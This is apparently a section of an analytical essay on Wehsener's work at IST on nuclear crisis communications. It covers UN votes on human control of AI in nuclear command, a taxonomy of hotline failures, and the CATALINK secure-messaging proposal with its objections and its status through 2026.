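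Governments have since discussed such rules more often than they have agreed on them. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems as a whole, which goes well beyond the decision covered in Lima, and called for confidence-building measures. However, Mennesson and Harjani (2026) point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-weapon state opposed it or abstained. The United States voted no, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

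The United Nations reported that a companion resolution on military AI in general passed by 167 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia among the opponents. According to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, the resolution led to a meeting in Geneva in June 2026, the first on the subject under UN auspices. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin judge that international efforts on AI and security grew in breadth and depth during 2025. The votes seem less encouraging for nuclear command, because the states that would have to change their behavior did not support the resolution.

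In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, according to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). This agreement covers far more decisions than the Lima statement, but "involved" is a weaker word than "control", since it would still describe the leader Lin imagined, who had only a machine's recommendation to go on.

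In *Averting AI Armageddon* (February 2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, urged the United States to work out exactly how and when to keep humans in the loop on nuclear processes. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the Shenzhen understanding will work in practice.

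## What did her work on crisis communications add?

Hotlines are one of the kinds of confidence-building measure in Wehsener's February 2023 report, and she wrote about them at more length in two other texts for IST. With Leah Walker, she classified the ways a hotline can fail. With Sylvia Mishra, she reported on a London workshop about CATALINK, IST's proposed system for leaders to exchange secure messages in a nuclear crisis.

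### How hotlines fail

Walker and Wehsener (2022), in *To the Point of Failure*, list 18 ways a crisis line can fail. The report brings Wehsener's known co-authored texts to five. It came out in November 2022, so she was writing for IST three months before the AI report.

They group the failures by cause. Operational failures come from neglect, such as poor maintenance or staff who no longer know the procedure. Accidental failures come from events nobody intended. On September 11, 2001, Vladimir Putin wanted reassurance about the raised American nuclear alert, but the White House could not reach President Bush on Air Force One to connect them. Adversaries can also jam, hack or sabotage a line. In an institutional failure, the equipment works but people do not use it, as when Chinese officials decline to answer American calls. Tong Zhao, a speaker at an IST event, attributed this reluctance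 to a fear that rivals would use the channel to spread disinformation.

The evidence behind the list is uneven. Eight of the 18 examples, including the 2018 false missile alert in Hawaii, concern other systems, and the noisy India-Pakistan hotline is the example for three failures. The examples show that these failures can happen but not how often they do.

Walker and Wehsener identified five priorities for governments: maintaining their hotlines, rehearsing with them, modernizing them, making them as convenient as a phone, and settling in advance who may send a message. A government can do much of this without negotiating with a rival. Convenience matters because some official equipment is so old that leaders text each other on commercial apps instead. French President Emmanuel Macron used WhatsApp with foreign counterparts and changed phones after reports that the Pegasus spyware had targeted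 him.

### The London workshop

IST held the workshop on May 3 and 4, 2023, with funding from the German and Swiss foreign ministries. Policymakers, diplomats, scholars and technical experts came from the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, India, Pakistan, China and Russia, and from NATO. This was an improvement on the February study, which had lacked Chinese and Russian voices, but because the workshop followed the Chatham House rule, readers cannot tell which views came from the Chinese and Russian participants.

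The participants agreed that existing channels were inadequate. A cyberattack could disable a line, and a deepfake could make a false message appear to come from a leader. Language models and deepfakes also make it harder to verify intelligence before sharing it with an ally or making a public statement. Wehsener and Mishra were especially concerned about informal talks over WhatsApp and Signal. These apps are not used everywhere, and cyberattacks before a nuclear launch could bring down the cellular networks they need. Most of the devices used for these talks are personal cell phones, which are hard to secure.

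On the second day, two groups worked through the same two invented crises. For a US-China crisis over Taiwan, they considered what leaders would need to communicate when several countries were involved, and how those needs would change if nuclear use became likely. For a crisis among China, India and Pakistan, they discussed how leaders would handle a breakdown in communication early on.

Players hesitated to recommend using force in either crisis, but they broadly agreed on moving military forces into the region to show resolve, which a rival could easily misread if no channel was working. Several thought hotlines were most useful while a government was still undecided about going to war, since a state that had already decided would be unlikely to reveal it. Wehsener and Mishra mostly merge the results of the two crises, so these are general expert opinions about hotlines and do not show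 how either crisis would unfold.

### How CATALINK would work

Eric Grosse, a former vice president of security and privacy engineering at Google, suggested the idea for CATALINK at a Stanford workshop on nuclear command systems in January 2019. Technology for Global Security, as IST was then called, developed it with two other non-profits, the Nautilus Institute and the Stanley Center for Peace and Security. They held a second Stanford workshop that October and set out the design in the Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020). The name combines "cataclysm" and "link".

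A message would travel as follows:

1. Well before any crisis, the two sides meet in person and exchange secret encryption keys. Each pair uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. The designers preferred this to the public-key encryption common on the internet, which a future quantum computer might break.
2. A leader enters a short text on the Puck, a small, very simple computer that encrypts it. The hardware and software designs are open, so each country can inspect them and have its own Pucks made in a factory it trusts.
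3. A component called the Broker chooses a route through whatever networks are available.
4. If normal links work, the message uses them. If they have failed, it goes through a wireless mesh network called ROCCS, in which each node passes messages on to others, so that traffic can go around a destroyed node. The 2020 designers thought ships were the most promising place for the nodes.
5. The recipient's Puck decrypts the message and returns a read receipt.

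This design deals with deepfakes fairly well because a text message has no voice or face to imitate, and the shared key shows that it came from a device belonging to the other side. The designers also suggested a password and a physical security key to check who is typing, but none of these safeguards can show that the message is true.

Speed is a more serious limit. The Nautilus Institute and its partners estimated that starting the Puck and writing, sending, decrypting and reading a message would take about 10 minutes if the recipient was ready. If a reply took as long, one exchange would take about 20 minutes, longer than the roughly 15 minutes Lowther and McGiffin gave for a submarine-launched missile's flight. Messages agreed and translated in advance could make exchanges much faster. Without them, CATALINK would be better suited to preventing a launch or ending a war than to discussing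 a missile already in flight.

The 2020 plan estimated that the first Puck prototype would cost $10 million to $12 million and the network $18 million to $22 million over two years. The network estimate seems low for a global system that has to survive a nuclear war.

### Objections and replies

Some London participants wanted to update existing hotlines, such as the one between the Indian and Pakistani foreign secretaries, before building anything like CATALINK. IST answers that CATALINK would add to existing hotlines, not replace them, and all the participants agreed that an additional system could help. This does not settle which should come first. Walker and Wehsener's five repairs are a good argument for starting with the existing hotlines, because they are cheaper and need less agreement between rivals. But repairs cannot help two countries that have no hotline between them. IST points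 out on the CATALINK website that some pairs of nuclear-armed states have no direct leader or military line, and that no hotline links several of them at once.

A harder objection was that some states may not want open channels. If silence makes a crisis more dangerous, a state that benefits from its rivals' fear has a reason to stay silent. Participants replied that communication was still critical for reducing uncertainty and preventing escalation. That explains why other countries should want a hotline, but not why a state that benefits from silence would answer it. *Securing the Signal* (Steins, 2025), a later IST report, describes a Chinese working paper that supports better communication only after wider security conditions improve. Steins reads this as a way to stall, though China may also sincerely distrust the channels, as Zhao suggested.

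Participants also agreed that equipment is useless without the political will to use it. Some thought military lines worked better than political ones because lives depend on them immediately, and cited the line between US and Russian forces in Syria. According to Steins, that line worked at first, but Russia later used it for vague threats. Before one attack, Russia told American forces to leave a position, and they replied that they were staying. The Russian side misread this and attacked anyway, and dozens of Russians became casualties. Both messages got through, so a more reliable device would not have helped.

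Governments that want a hotline can set one up quickly. South Korea, Japan and the United States activated a three-way line in October 2023, three months after announcing it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. But these countries are on friendly terms, and CATALINK is meant for adversaries.

Wehsener and Mishra concluded that technical work should continue so that political disputes do not stop all progress. Some of their participants thought technical cooperation was a good place to start. But the Syrian case supports the majority, who considered political consensus essential and suggested setting the technical discussion aside for a while.

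The participants disagreed about who should have CATALINK. Some wanted it for military commanders as well as leaders. Others wanted to include states without nuclear weapons, since a nuclear crisis is likely to involve one, as the war in Ukraine does. Still others thought only heads of state should have it, and some participants feared that having many parties on one system would make signals confusing.

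More users would also make the keys harder to manage. If every pair of users needs its own key, *n* users need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 keys. The nine nuclear-armed states would need 36. The 2020 designers also considered adding the five NATO countries that could deliver American nuclear weapons. That would raise the total to 91, and each key would be exchanged in person.

### Which parts were Wehsener's

Grosse, not Wehsener, proposed CATALINK, and staff of the three organizations wrote up the design without naming individual authors. Wehsener spoke on "NC3 Meets Deep Learning" at the workshop on October 21, 2019, two weeks before her article with Reiner appeared. The talk is the earliest dated record of her work.

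The Nautilus Institute and its partners repeated the article's estimate that 39 percent of NC3 systems could use AI, probably taking it from her talk. They argued that commanders who rely on AI under time pressure will have more need for a reliable way to check its assessments. Her AI research therefore probably contributed to the case for CATALINK, though not to its engineering.

Wehsener and Mishra credit the two crises used in the London workshop to "IST's CATALINK team" without listing its members. The ideas and objections came from the participants. Wehsener's documented contribution was co-writing the report, including its conclusions. She deserves more credit for the 2022 study, because she and Walker devised or adapted its classification and chose the five repairs themselves.

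Both texts have had some influence within IST. Steins cites the 2022 study on the lack of shared rules for hotlines and the London report on why crisis communication fails. He also uses the February 2023 report in his case for confidence-building measures. No source shows a government changing a hotline because of her work.

### CATALINK up to 2026

As of December 2026, no government is known to have adopted CATALINK. *The CATALINK Brief* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), says some prototype code is public but still refers to what will happen "if states choose to adopt" the system. In an undated article, writers from IST and the European Leadership Network, a London-based security organization, said the project had gone beyond the concept stage and was ready for nuclear-armed states to evaluate. In September 2026, IST (2026) still described its achievement as designing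 a blueprint.

Switzerland and Germany have agreed to support the project through 2027, but neither has nuclear weapons, and rival nuclear powers would have to install the system. In January 2023 the Institute for Security and Technology's *Nuclear Crisis Communications* suggested bringing them in through existing talks among the P5, the five nuclear-weapon states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes. It also suggested a working group of the P5 and the Stockholm Initiative, a group of non-nuclear states. India and Pakistan belong to neither group, although they were central to one of the London crises.

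IST held another workshop in Geneva on February 18, 2026. David Helvey, a former senior Pentagon official, told participants that even the most resilient military link fails if one side hesitates to respond. The participants then played through a crisis among four fictional nuclear-armed countries. The crisis began when damage to undersea cables cut internet and secure military communications.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026), players in the exercise found it increasingly hard to tell deliberate deception from technical failure. They tried social media and public speeches, but these created new doubts about what was credible. Intermediaries could confirm that a message was real but could cause long delays. IST calls these findings preliminary. They are plausible, but the scenario removed the normal channels at the start,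 so it was almost bound to show that losing them is dangerous. IST does not report a round in which players had CATALINK, so the exercise is evidence that leaders need a backup, but not that CATALINK would work.

The idea of crisis communication channels has more diplomatic support than the device. At the NPT review conference in spring 2026, 50 countries backed a Swiss-organized statement that listed such channels among the measures that had helped prevent nuclear conflict. The conference ended without an agreed document. In July, the Institute for Security and Technology's *RevCon Ended Without Consensus. Risk Reduction Did Not* (2026) conceded that the political moment for a multilateral channel "may feel far off". It urged the P5 to disclose the state of their existing hotlines and commit to timelines for fixing them, much as some London participants had wanted.
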